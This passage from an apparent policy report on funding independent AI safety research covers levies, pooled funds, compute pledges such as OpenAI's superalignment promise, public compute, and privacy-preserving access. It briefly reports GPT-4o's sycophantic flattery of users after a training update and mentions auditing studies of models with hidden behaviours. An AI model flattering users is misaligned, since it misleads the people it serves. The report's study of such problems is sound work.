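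It helps to sort questions by whether the evidence exists and, if it doesn't, who could create it. OpenAI has no sycophancy score from before the launch because it did not run the test. An outside researcher with access to that model could still run the test today, but no right of access would help if OpenAI has deleted every copy. A rule requiring companies to keep old versions of their models would therefore make more questions answerable later, even if it gave nobody immediate access.

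Outsiders can sometimes collect evidence without the company's help. Mozilla recommended crowdsourcing data on how people use these models, and users can donate their own conversations. But volunteers are unlikely to be typical users, and a teenager in crisis is unlikely to donate. The evidence may also be held by a different company. Strauss and colleagues point out that when a business builds its own product on a model, the product may lack the safeguards in the developer's app, and that hardly any published research examines what businesses use instead. Even if a frontier developer opened all its records, they might not show which safeguards those businesses use.

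Testimony needs checking because people forget, and those who approved a bad launch have reasons to remember it favorably. Emails and meeting notes from the time are better evidence of what someone knew. Interviews help most with what the documents leave out, such as an objection a tester raised only in conversation.

### What open models can stand in for

Some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Researchers get the second and third levels of access to these open-weight models without asking permission, although they still need compute.

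Open models are good for developing methods. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks against GPT-4 and Claude 2 using open models, then tried them on the closed ones. *AuditBench* used Meta's open Llama 3.3, so other teams can repeat the work. Anthropic's original auditing game model was closed, but Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released an open version in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

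Outside researchers can also test whether an explanation is plausible. A university team could train an open model with simulated thumbs-up ratings, increase the weight of those ratings step by step, and watch for flattery. If flattery appeared, OpenAI's explanation would look more likely. The experiment would not show what happened to GPT-4o, because the team would have to guess at the other signals, the data and the users.

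*AuditBench* gives a reason for caution about applying results from open models to closed ones. All of its main models began as the same version of Llama, yet tools that worked on models trained in one way often failed on models trained in another. If results do not carry over between two versions of one open model, they may not carry over to a different company's product. A researcher can at least repeat the behavioural part of the study on the closed model and see whether it reacts in the same way.

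Open models cannot replace closed ones for studying behaviour that only the most capable systems show. Seven of the researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed raised this problem, and one complained that open models struggled to keep track of what x and y stood for in a conversation. That example is dated because open models have improved a great deal since 2023, but the problem returns whenever a new ability appears first in a closed model. Open models also don't contain another company's user records or the reasons for that company's decisions.

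### Privacy, trade secrets and stolen weights

Companies have real reasons to refuse access. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and removing names from a conversation does not protect them if other details identify them. The mix of reward signals is a trade secret that competitors would like to copy. Even limited access can reveal such secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite work that used the probabilities a model assigns to words to infer its size and design. Theft of the weights is worse, because a thief can copy them indefinitely and train away the safeguards. RUSI, a British defence think tank, has drawn up a matrix that matches types of access to these security risks.

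Companies also have less respectable reasons for limiting access. Strauss and colleagues observe that disclosing records may expose a company to lawsuits, and a company worried about lawsuits can easily say it is protecting users' privacy. Casper and colleagues doubt that auditors are an unusual danger to trade secrets, given how often AI companies hire each other's staff. Still, even generous arrangements have limits. When Anthropic gave six people from METR access close to an employee's in October 2026, Reuters reported that customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remained off limits.

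Companies can let researchers use material without handing it over. Researchers can run almost any analysis on a model through a suitable interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. Casper and colleagues also suggest giving researchers a mock model and mock data for writing and debugging their programs, and having the company run those programs on the real model and data. For work that needs freer access, they propose secure rooms on the company's premises, and compare this to how nuclear sites are inspected.

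A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot look into. The researcher and the company first agree on a program, such as one that counts flattering replies. The enclave proves cryptographically that it is running only that program, so the company cannot secretly change the analysis. The company then loads its encrypted conversations into the enclave, where the program reads them. Only the agreed result comes out, so the researcher never sees the conversations.

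The result itself can still reveal private information. A count of users in a small village who discussed a rare disease may identify one of them. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise to the answer. One person can change a count of users by at most 1, so the system adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 0.1, the answer is off by about 10 on average, and any one person's presence changes the chance of a given answer by no more than about 11 percent. If 4,000 people received dangerous medical advice, an error of 10 hardly matters. If only six people in the village did, the noise protects their privacy but also hides the result the researcher wanted. Each further question weakens the protection, so after ten such queries the total ε is 1, and one person's presence could make a given set of answers up to 2.7 times as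 likely.

These tools suit questions that a researcher can state in advance, but they are awkward for someone who needs to read a few hundred conversations before she knows what to count. Charnock and colleagues add that the tools need to become more efficient at large computations, and that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once. Zero-knowledge proofs could let a company prove that a published test score came from a particular model without revealing the model, but producing them for large systems takes a lot of computation.

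An enclave also provides no way to check whether the company loaded all of its records. If OpenAI left out the worst weekend, the program would count the remaining conversations correctly and still give the wrong answer. A company can deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs with an outside body every day, so that any later deletion can be detected. Someone would still have to check that the logs were complete when the company took each fingerprint.

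## Raising money through levies and pooled funds

Researchers need little more than money to answer some questions, such as how often ChatGPT praises bad plans. AI companies could provide that money through a levy or a pooled fund. Whoever designs the levy or fund has to decide who pays, what the charge is based on, what the rate is, who collects the money, who chooses the research, and who can end it.

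### Who pays

If a study costs 10 and is worth 3 to each of five companies, no company will fund it alone. If all five pay 2, each gains 1, but each would gain more by letting the other four pay. Voluntary pools therefore tend to stay small.

In 1993 the economist Paul Romer proposed a way around this, which he called self-organizing industry investment boards. Companies in an industry would vote on a levy, and if enough of them agreed, the government would make all of them pay. Each company could then choose which of several competing boards received its money, so a board that spent badly would lose its income.

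Romer's boards would suit the five companies in the example, but they would do much less for research that mainly benefits people outside the industry or that might lead to expensive findings for the companies. Companies have no reason to vote for a levy to study harms they don't pay for, and they could move their money to another board if one funded a study they didn't want. A legislature has to impose the levy for that kind of research, and someone other than the companies paying it has to choose the studies.

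Until 2025, every licensed gambling operator in Britain had to contribute money each year towards researching, preventing or treating gambling harm, but operators could choose how much to give because the regulator had no power to set the amount. According to the UK's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024), contributions varied widely, many operators did not pay their fair share, and four large ones provided the vast majority of the money. A compulsory levy replaced this system in April 2025.

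The government had considered putting those four operators in a category of their own. It dropped the idea because mergers could make the category obsolete and because it might penalise companies for having been generous earlier. A law that named today's frontier developers would have the same faults, so an AI levy should define its payers by size or activity.

### The AI Assessment Fund

The best-developed proposal for AI is a voluntary pooled fund. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) worry that the organisations that test frontier models are small and often depend on the companies they assess. They compare this with Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud.

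Under one proposal, AI companies would pay into an AI Assessment Fund run by an independent nonprofit, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. Each assessor would move on from a company after a set period. A protected channel would let assessors report interference.

Each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, such as spending on data centres, chips and other lasting assets. Koivula and Tlaie put the top companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would owe roughly $10 million to $50 million, close to what a large American company pays its auditors.

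Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up from about $410 billion in 2025. With a 0.05 percent levy on the 2026 total, the four companies would owe about $363 million, or $91 million each on average. This is an upper bound for the four, because the total includes items such as warehouses and ordinary cloud servers. Even a third of the $363 million would be more than ten times what the industry's existing pooled fund has raised since 2023.

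The proposed fund would pay for assessments of particular companies' models, which leaves out much of the research that companies neglect, such as work on accidents involving agents from different companies. A government could use the same formula but write a wider purpose into the law.

### What to charge them on

Capital spending is a poor base for an AI levy because some frontier developers rent much of their computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the four companies in that $725 billion. When a developer rents, the data centre appears in the landlord's accounts. The landlord might raise the rent to cover the levy, but it has little control over how its tenant trains or tests a model. The landlord may also be in a country that does not charge the levy.

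Three invented companies show how much it matters what a levy is charged on. Owner builds its own data centres, Renter trains its models on machines that belong to a company outside the levy, and Newcomer has trained one large model but has few customers. The government wants to raise a total of $100 million a year from them.

| Base, with amounts for Owner, Renter and Newcomer | Charge | Owner pays | Renter pays | Newcomer pays |
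|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending: $99bn, $1bn, none | 0.1% | $99m | $1m | $0 |
| AI revenue: $19.5bn, $30bn, $0.5bn | 0.2% | $39m | $60m | $1m |
| Research spending: $16bn, $20bn, $4bn | 0.25% | $40m | $50m | $10m |
| Training compute: 5, 4 and 1 units of 10²⁶ operations | $10m a unit | $50m | $40m | $10m |

A levy on AI revenue is the easiest kind to audit, and revenue roughly tracks how many people use a product. But a company that builds AI into its search engine has to decide how much of its income comes from AI, and a company that gives its models away may owe nothing. A levy on research spending makes all research more expensive, including safety research. Exempting safety research would encourage companies to relabel other work as safety.

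A levy on training compute would apply to Newcomer before it has sold anything, so it is a good way to fund research on dangerous new abilities. It is less suited to funding research on everyday harm, since a model that is cheap to train can have millions of lonely users. A sensible compromise would be to charge AI revenue and set a minimum payment for anyone who trains a model above a certain size. With a $5 million minimum, Newcomer would pay $5 million instead of $1 million.

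Companies will dispute the measurement whichever base a government picks. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the European Commission charges the largest platforms an annual fee to cover the cost of supervising them. It divides the cost according to each service's monthly users. Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 fees, which the Commission based on user counts that used data from other companies.

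In September 2025, the EU's General Court annulled both fee decisions because it ruled that the Commission had put the counting method in the wrong kind of legal act (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Services Act*, 2025). The court found no error in the duty to pay, and kept the fees in force while the Commission corrected the method. The judges did not decide whether the outside data were a fair way to count users (Tar and Newman, *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*, 2025).

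By March 2026, both rulings were under appeal and nine other challenges were pending, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Every platform had still paid its 2025 fee on time. The litigation has so far created more uncertainty for the Commission than financial loss. *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* (Brandstätter, 2026) describes a different problem for smaller services. Without a clear method for counting users, a service near the threshold of 45 million cannot be sure whether it falls under the Commission's direct supervision. An AI levy based on compute would need its counting rules in the law from the start, including whether to count failed training runs and later rounds of training.

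An AI levy should also avoid the European fee's cap, which limits each provider's payment to 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income (European Commission 2023). Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle* reports the two companies' complaint that the cap spares loss-making rivals with many users. Under a similar cap, an AI developer that lost money training the world's largest model could owe nothing.

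### How much to charge

A government can decide how much money a levy should raise and then set the rate to match. The British government wanted £90 million to £100 million a year to address gambling harm, found that its proposed rates would raise about £84 million, and increased them slightly. Online operators now pay 1.1 percent of what they keep after paying out winnings, high-street bookmakers pay 0.5 percent, and some others pay as little as 0.1 percent. The differences reflect the harm associated with each kind of gambling and the higher running costs of physical premises.

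The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, according to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*, well above the target. Ian Murray's parliamentary answer *Gambling* (2025) reported that about 83 percent came from online operators. The government had estimated the target from what similar services cost in other areas of health, and admitted that it lacked the evidence to calculate the need precisely. AI policymakers would be in much the same position, since counts of published papers do not show how much research is enough.

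A levy set at a fixed percentage also raises more as the industry grows, whether or not there are enough good projects to fund. The 0.05 percent charge would have raised about $205 million from the four companies in 2025 and $363 million in 2026, an increase of 77 percent, and nobody can train 77 percent more safety researchers in a year. The European fee avoids this problem because it is based each year on estimated costs. The Commission estimated that supervision would cost €58.2 million in 2025, spent €42.6 million, and will take the surplus of €15.7 million into account when it estimates its costs for 2027. An AI levy could keep a fixed rate and save any surplus, up to a limit, for years when it raises less.

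Companies may pass the cost of a levy on to their customers. At the 0.2 percent revenue rate in the table, a $20 subscription would rise by at most about 4 cents. Anthropic, which is funding research on ways to tax the gains from AI, says evidence is lacking on who would ultimately bear such taxes. But at these rates it matters little who bears them, and it is reasonable for people who use a product to help pay for research on whether it harms others.

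The greater danger is that a levy protects large companies from smaller competitors. A company with thousands of staff can easily handle the paperwork, while a start-up may struggle. Exempting small companies helps, but a sharp threshold penalizes those that grow just past it. If companies with AI revenue over $1 billion paid 0.2 percent of all of it, one that grew from just under $1 billion to $1.1 billion would go from owing nothing to owing $2.2 million. If the levy applied only to revenue above $1 billion, the company would owe $200,000.

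### Keeping the money for research

Finance ministries dislike reserving money for one purpose and may try to use it for another, but the law can limit this. Britain's Gambling Act restricts the gambling levy to research, prevention and treatment, and the government has assigned 20 percent of it, about £24 million in the first year, to research. The regulations that created the levy do not fix this split, so a later government could apparently give research a smaller share. The first formal review, which the government expects by 2030, will look at the split.

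In Europe, the Commission may spend the platform fee only on certain supervisory tasks. This stops other departments from using the money, but it also keeps most of it from research. Of the €42.6 million the Commission spent in 2025, roughly €10,000, excluding computer support for the access portal, went to preparatory work for researchers' access to platform data. If a law reserves AI levy money for "oversight", the money could easily go to inspectors and lawyers instead of the neglected research.

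Reserving levy revenue for research does not stop a government from cutting its other research funding. Suppose it already spends £30 million from ordinary taxes on AI safety research. If a levy adds £24 million and the government then cuts its spending from ordinary taxes to £10 million, researchers gain only £4 million.

Australia limits this problem by tying public money to the levy. Its farmers pay levies on what they produce, and industry research corporations spend the money. These corporations have a combined budget of several hundred million Australian dollars a year. The federal government generally matches eligible research spending, up to 0.5 percent of the value of the industry's output. An industry with an output of A$10 billion can therefore get at most A$50 million in matching funds, however much its growers contribute. Matching makes sense for farm research, which benefits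 many small producers. It is harder to justify for rich companies studying the harms of their own products, though a smaller public contribution would give the government a reason to watch how the money is spent.

### Who chooses the research

A fund loses much of its value if companies can steer it away from awkward questions. The Health Effects Institute, an American nonprofit that studies air pollution, has dealt with this problem since 1980. Carmakers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fund the institute through grants and contributions rather than a levy.

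The Health Effects Institute's sponsors help identify research needs for its five-year plan, but they do not choose the studies. The institute publishes a call for proposals, and outside experts assess the applications. Its research committee selects the winners, and the board gives final approval after checking how the committee made its choice. When a study is finished, a separate review committee examines it and publishes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. The institute's *About HEI* describes the two committees as independent of the sponsors and of each other.

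Carmakers might not have chosen to pay for some of the results. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes a study in which researchers found that national limits on exhaust fumes had probably reduced harm to newborn babies, while local measures against traffic congestion had little effect. One result cannot prove independence, and this one pleased the other sponsor, the regulator. But the model works partly because carmakers and their regulator often want different answers, so both have a use for a referee they trust. A government that wants its national AI companies to succeed, by contrast, may prefer the same reassuring answers as the companies do.

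Some proposals give companies a larger role. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mark suggests an industry-funded body modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Every member company would have a board seat, a government agency would approve the independent directors, and safety staff on loan from the companies would help write the rules for audits. Mark concedes that the industry might capture such a body but argues that companies already influence policy through lobbying, which is harder to see. This is a fair argument for letting company engineers explain how their systems work, but a weak one for letting companies vote on which studies to fund, because a company could then stop an embarrassing study without lobbying anyone.

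Britain now sends most of the research share of its gambling levy to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. The regulator gets a smaller part, £2.8 million in 2026–27, for its own research. The new national centre for research on gambling harm, which UKRI funds, describes itself as free from industry involvement. But Times Higher Education's *Gambling research 'at risk of going backwards' despite new levy* reports that a UKRI call for proposals allowed partnerships with industry where the research needed them. UKRI clarified that its definition of industry covered all sectors, but a critic said gambling-funded bodies could still take part and steer the research. AI researchers would often need to work with company engineers, so banning industry partnerships would be too strict. A better rule would let companies supply facts and equipment but give them no right to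 change the research question or delay the results.

Pooling the money does not remove every conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie point out that an assessor may own shares in a company she used to work for, or hope to work for one she is assessing. A fund can require grantees to disclose such interests and can refuse to fund anyone with a direct stake in the result.

### Who can end it

Research on slow harms needs long-term funding. To learn whether chatbots make teenagers lonelier, researchers might have to follow the same people for ten years, and a fund that closed after three would leave the study unfinished.

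Australian wool growers vote every three years on the rate of the levy that funds their research body, and they can choose zero. In 2018 they cut the rate from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. Voting keeps a research body useful to the people who pay for it, but AI companies with the same power could end a fund just as its research began to reveal problems.

Public money can also shrink quickly. The EPA's grant for the Health Effects Institute's main air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million in the year ending June 2024 to $2.2 million the following year, while industry contributions stayed near $5.3 million. The institute says its funding from the two sides is typically balanced, but that year it was not. The EPA has since promised $15 million over five years, according to the grants database HigherGov. That averages $3 million a year, still below the earlier level.

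Even a switch to a better funding system can interrupt work. When Britain introduced its compulsory gambling levy, some charities faced a gap between the old funding and the new, and the government set up a three-month fund to help them (SBC News, *Government clears the air for gambling charities with transition grants*, 2026). An AI fund can protect its longest projects by setting aside their full cost at the start. If a ten-year study costs £1 million a year, the fund reserves £10 million when it awards the grant, so the study continues even if a later government abolishes the levy.

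### What companies give voluntarily

The industry already has a pooled fund, the AI Safety Fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, set it up in October 2023 with several philanthropic partners. It raised a little over $10 million. An independent nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first, but the forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing (Frontier Model Forum, *AI Safety Fund*). Koivula and Tlaie cite the fund's original management as a precedent because it was independent, which is no longer the case.

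Its grants have still supported neglected work. In December 2025 it announced 11 grants totaling more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. Two concern systems of many AI agents, and the rest deal mostly with biological and cyber risks and with testing agents. Judging by the titles in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, none is about discrimination or how chatbots affect their users' lives. The forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects.

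Anthropic has since promised far more on its own, committing $200 million in June 2026 to outside research on how to prepare society for AI's economic effects. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) lists five priorities, including retraining workers, supporting the incomes of people who lose their jobs and sharing the gains from AI. Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, and the fund will not directly pay for anything below $1 million. The average grant in the AI Safety Fund's second round was about half that minimum.

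The Anthropic fund could produce valuable evidence about jobs, and large trials of income support need large grants. But Anthropic chose the subject, and none of the five priorities covers the safety of its own models. A graduate student who wanted $40,000 to measure how often Claude encourages bad decisions would need another funder. Making companies spend a fixed share of their income on safety, or giving them a tax credit for it, would raise more money but also let them choose the research questions.

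Voluntary funding works best when companies and the public want the same answer, or when a funder needs to start quickly while a legislature debates. A levy is better for research that companies would prefer not to see, provided they don't control the fund.

### Questions that money leaves closed

The Health Effects Institute's researchers can measure the air beside a road without asking a carmaker. An AI fund would lack this advantage. It could not buy the evidence behind the GPT-4o update, for example, because OpenAI does not sell its test records or the details of its training.

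A fund could offer to pay OpenAI to retrain the model without the thumbs-up signal, but the company could refuse, and the money would not remove its conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge this limit and say their assessors would need sufficient access as well as funding. A single law could impose both a levy and a duty to open certain records, but the duty would have to apply even to companies that had paid the levy in full. Otherwise, companies could pay to keep those records closed.

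## Securing computing power for outside research

Researchers with grants can rent computing power, and for many safety studies the bill is small. They lack enough computing power when they have to train models rather than only query them, especially if they must train many slightly different versions of the same model.

### What experiments cost

The rough costs below assume that a company charges $25 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and that an advanced AI chip rents for $3 an hour and does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Training a model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is its number of weights and D is the number of tokens it learns from. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

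| Experiment | Computing needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Send a released model 200 messages, 20 times each, at 1,000 tokens per exchange | 4 million tokens | $100 |
| Study an open model's activations for two weeks | 8 chips for 336 hours | $8,000 |
| Train a mid-sized model from scratch (30 billion weights, 2 trillion tokens) | 250,000 chip-hours | $750,000 |
| Repeat a frontier training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 350 million chip-hours | $1 billion |

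Compute hardly limits the first two experiments. Measuring how often a chatbot praises bad plans costs far more in salary than in tokens. Querying gets expensive when AI agents work for hours. If ten agents trade in a simulated market and each uses 400,000 tokens per run, a thousand runs cost $100,000 at $25 per million tokens.

Training costs multiply because researchers need to compare several versions of a model. To separate three suspected causes of a behaviour, a team would train eight versions, one for each combination of causes. Eight mid-sized models trained from scratch would cost $6 million. If the suspected causes come late in training, as they did in the GPT-4o update, the team can start from a finished open model and train it a little further. An extra 100 million tokens would take about 12 chip-hours, or less than $40. Reinforcement learning costs more because the model also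 has to write the answers it learns from, and failed attempts add to the cost of any project. Even so, a modest grant would cover many such experiments.

Repeating a frontier model's training run would cost about a hundred times what the AI Safety Fund has raised, excluding staff costs. OpenAI acknowledges that independent researchers often struggle to do alignment work that depends on frontier models and a lot of compute. An obvious remedy is to ask companies, which have both, to set some aside for outside research.

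### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind, but the compute was for its own staff rather than outsiders. The company's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. It called the team its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute.

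Ten months later the team no longer existed. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to the promised 20 percent, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. Researchers could request extra chips between OpenAI's quarterly compute budget meetings, but the sources said the company's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. The team published a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

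Most of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever stopped working with the team, which lost the only member influential enough to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also quit, told Fortune (2024) that resignations had decimated the company's research staff working on the safety of future, more powerful AI.

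Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Leike wrote publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", and heise online's *OpenAI complicates work to control a superintelligence* cites a TechCrunch report that the company often refused requests for even a fraction of the promised amount. Kahn and TechCrunch may have spoken to some of the same people. These accounts are strong evidence that the team received far less than 20 percent, but they don't show how much compute other teams spent on the same problem.

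In a letter that July (US Senate, 2024), Brian Schatz and four other senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what share of its compute went to safety research. OpenAI replied that it would keep its promise to devote 20 percent of its compute to safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). In a post reproduced by NDTV, Altman said the promise covered safety efforts "across the entire company".

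This promise was looser than the original. The 2023 announcement allowed for several teams, so OpenAI could fairly say that the compute was never for one team alone. But the announcement reserved the compute for controlling superhuman AI, and described the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate, existing work. Altman's wording could also cover work on ChatGPT.

### Writing a promise that someone can check

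One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 chips by July 2023. If it had promised 20 percent every year, alignment researchers should have had 20 chips from the start. If it had promised 5 percent a year for four years, they should have had five. It could also have given them one chip in each of the first three years and 17 in the fourth. Under that last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little computing power for three years without breaking its promise, and nobody could prove a breach before July 2027.

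The total that a percentage is taken from matters as much as the percentage itself. OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023, so the amount stayed fixed as the company grew. It has since committed to roughly $1.4 trillion of spending over eight years, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren. If a company with 100 chips promised 20 of them and then grew to 1,000 chips, the promise would cover 2 percent of the total. A promise meant to grow with the company should be a share of the compute it runs in each period, including rented machines. A fixed minimum would protect researchers if the company shrank.

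A clause for outside research might require the company to give researchers chosen by an independent fund, each quarter, chip-hours equal to 1 percent of those it used in the previous quarter, adjusted for chip speed. Researchers could save unused hours for up to a year, since a project may need little compute for months and then a lot at once. An auditor would check the total against the company's data-centre records and cloud bills.

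The clause also needs to define safety research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models for dangerous behaviour takes about 20 percent as much compute as the activity being monitored. If a company uses 60 of its 100 units of compute on monitored activity, the monitoring uses another 12. The company could then report 12 percent of its compute as "safety" without running any new experiments. Companies have to do this monitoring anyway to operate their models safely, so it should not count towards a research quota.

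Reserving computing power for an internal team is risky because the company can dissolve the team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI later dissolved another team, a seven-person group that promoted its mission. An outside fund would survive a reorganisation, and its researchers would not need an ally in the company's leadership to get computing time.

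Finally, the clause should specify what happens if the company delivers less than it owes. If it owes a million chip-hours and delivers 600,000, it could pay the fund the market price of the missing 400,000, or $1.2 million at $3 an hour. That would be enough if researchers could rent similar chips elsewhere. If they needed the hours to run the company's own closed model, money would not replace them, and the penalty would have to be high enough that the company would rather deliver the hours than pay it.

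### How large a share, and at whose expense

The right percentage is much harder to settle than the wording. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that companies commit a quarter of their compute to safety once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scores 169. The 25 percent comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of capital costs. This is a weak basis, because the cost of making a reactor safe is a poor guide to how much AI safety research is worth doing. Tying the commitment to a future score is a better idea, because companies may accept a distant obligation more readily than an immediate one. A contract would have to specify the version of the index, since a change in its method could move the deadline.

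The compute also has to come from some other use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its compute among customers, safety research and research on more capable models. Taking compute from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time but also makes customers wait longer for better services. Which source involves the smaller loss therefore depends on how much customers gain when the developer finishes its most advanced models. If they gain a lot, the loss is smaller when the compute comes from customers alone.

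Gan finds that safety work funded by customers should come early. With his baseline budget, it cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. The starting probabilities are assumptions, so these figures are not forecasts. The model concerns a developer's own safety research, and outsiders with less access might learn less from the same compute. Still, the finding is a reason to reject a promise that delays most of the compute until the final year. Gan also finds little downside to committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless that research also makes models more capable.

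### Public computing

Governments can supply compute themselves instead of depending on companies' promises. The largest machine in the UK's AI Research Resource, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. At the speed assumed in the table, it could train the mid-sized model in about two days, but the frontier run would take more than seven years. In 2025 the government announced £1 billion to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. Twenty such machines could finish the frontier run in four or five months, though frontier runs will probably have grown by then. The government promised its AI safety institute priority on these machines, but that does not guarantee university safety researchers any particular share.

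The US National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation started as a pilot in 2024, combines time on government supercomputers with donations from companies rather than running a single machine of its own. OpenAI offered up to $1 million of model credits for work on safety, testing and social effects. The task force that designed the resource had recommended $2.6 billion over six years, which would pay for two or three frontier runs at the table's prices. In 2025 the foundation offered up to $35 million over five years for a centre to operate the resource. The pilot's first call for projects focused on safe and trustworthy AI, but this is a weaker commitment than permanently reserving a share of the resource for such work.

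SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute but does not build or fund it. It requires a consortium to design the cluster and report by January 2027, if the legislature provides the money. CalCompute is meant to advance safe and ethical AI, but the law does not set aside a percentage of the cluster for safety research.

All three programmes serve many sciences or industries, so safety researchers may have to compete with drug designers or weather forecasters. Reserving 10 percent of Isambard-AI would give safety researchers about 4.8 million chip-hours a year, enough to train 19 mid-sized models from scratch. This would support a substantial programme of outside research without requiring any AI company's agreement.

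### Credits from AI companies

Companies often prefer to give credits, which researchers can spend only on the company's own services. Cloud credits pay for time on chips, which researchers can use to train or examine open models. Model credits pay for answers from a finished model and are useful mainly for the first experiment in the table. The Alignment Project, a British-led research fund, attaches cloud credits to its grants, and several companies give model credits through their own programmes for researchers.

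The largest recent example is in biosecurity. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the British government announced £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, supported by up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a government paper reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, OpenAI will provide £100 million in compute and model credits, and Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits along with technical support. Both will give the lab trusted access to their models, which matters because ordinary safeguards may block legitimate questions about dangerous germs.

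The lab will begin by trying to detect outbreaks earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. This work could save many lives, but it mostly uses the companies' models rather than studying whether they are safe. A government that wanted safety research would have to write it into the agreement.

Credits usually cost the company less than their face value. Suppose £100 of credits buys answers that cost £30 in electricity and wear on the chips. If the chips would otherwise have sat idle, the gift costs the company £30. If its data centres are full, it may have to turn away customers who would have paid £100, so the gift costs the full £100. Unused credits cost nothing, which is one reason to read "up to £200 million" carefully. Even at face value, Anthropic's £100 million (about $134 million) is roughly 1 percent of its annual operating expenses, which CNA's *UK government sets out $800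 million of AI security funding* puts at more than $12 billion.

Credits may also be worth less than their face value to recipients. A lab that would have spent only £20 million of its own money on Claude gains less from £100 million of Claude credits than from the same amount in cash. It cannot use the credits to hire a biologist, and it may choose projects that suit the donor's model over better ones that don't. A government that adds credits to public spending should therefore report the credits separately.

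A donor company can also retire the model version that a study depends on, tighten the filters halfway through, or end the programme. Its terms of use may forbid customers from using a model's answers to train a competing model, which could stop researchers from building an open copy to study. A written agreement can require the company to keep particular versions available until a project ends and to permit the tests that the project needs. It should also let researchers publish without the donor's approval. Even then, a lab that hopes for another £100 million from the company may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass it.

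### What extra compute cannot recover

A researcher with $1 billion still could not repeat the training of GPT-4o, because she would not have OpenAI's data or reward signals.

Training many open models with different recipes would not establish which recipe OpenAI had used, since several may produce the same flattery. In the earlier thumbs-up example, a signal with a weight of either 0.4 or 0.6 would favour the flattering answer. More careful measurements might rule out some recipes, but they would not show which of the remaining ones OpenAI had used. She also could not get the closed model's weights by buying its answers, no matter how many she bought.

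OpenAI could make the experiment possible by lending her its chips, the saved versions of GPT-4o, the training data and the reward signals. She could get chips from someone else, but only OpenAI can provide the rest.

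## Public AI safety institutes as researchers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind often let the UK's AI Security Institute test new models before release. The institute is part of the government and employs its own scientists, so it can study unreleased models that even a university with a large grant would never see.

To do research that companies don't, a public AI safety institute needs scientists whom the companies would like to hire, and money to pay them and run their experiments. It needs access to models, preferably before release and with the safeguards turned off. It also has to be free to study subjects that companies or ministers find awkward and to publish the results. Without that freedom, even an institute with plenty of staff, money and access may leave the public no better informed.

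### How Britain built its institute

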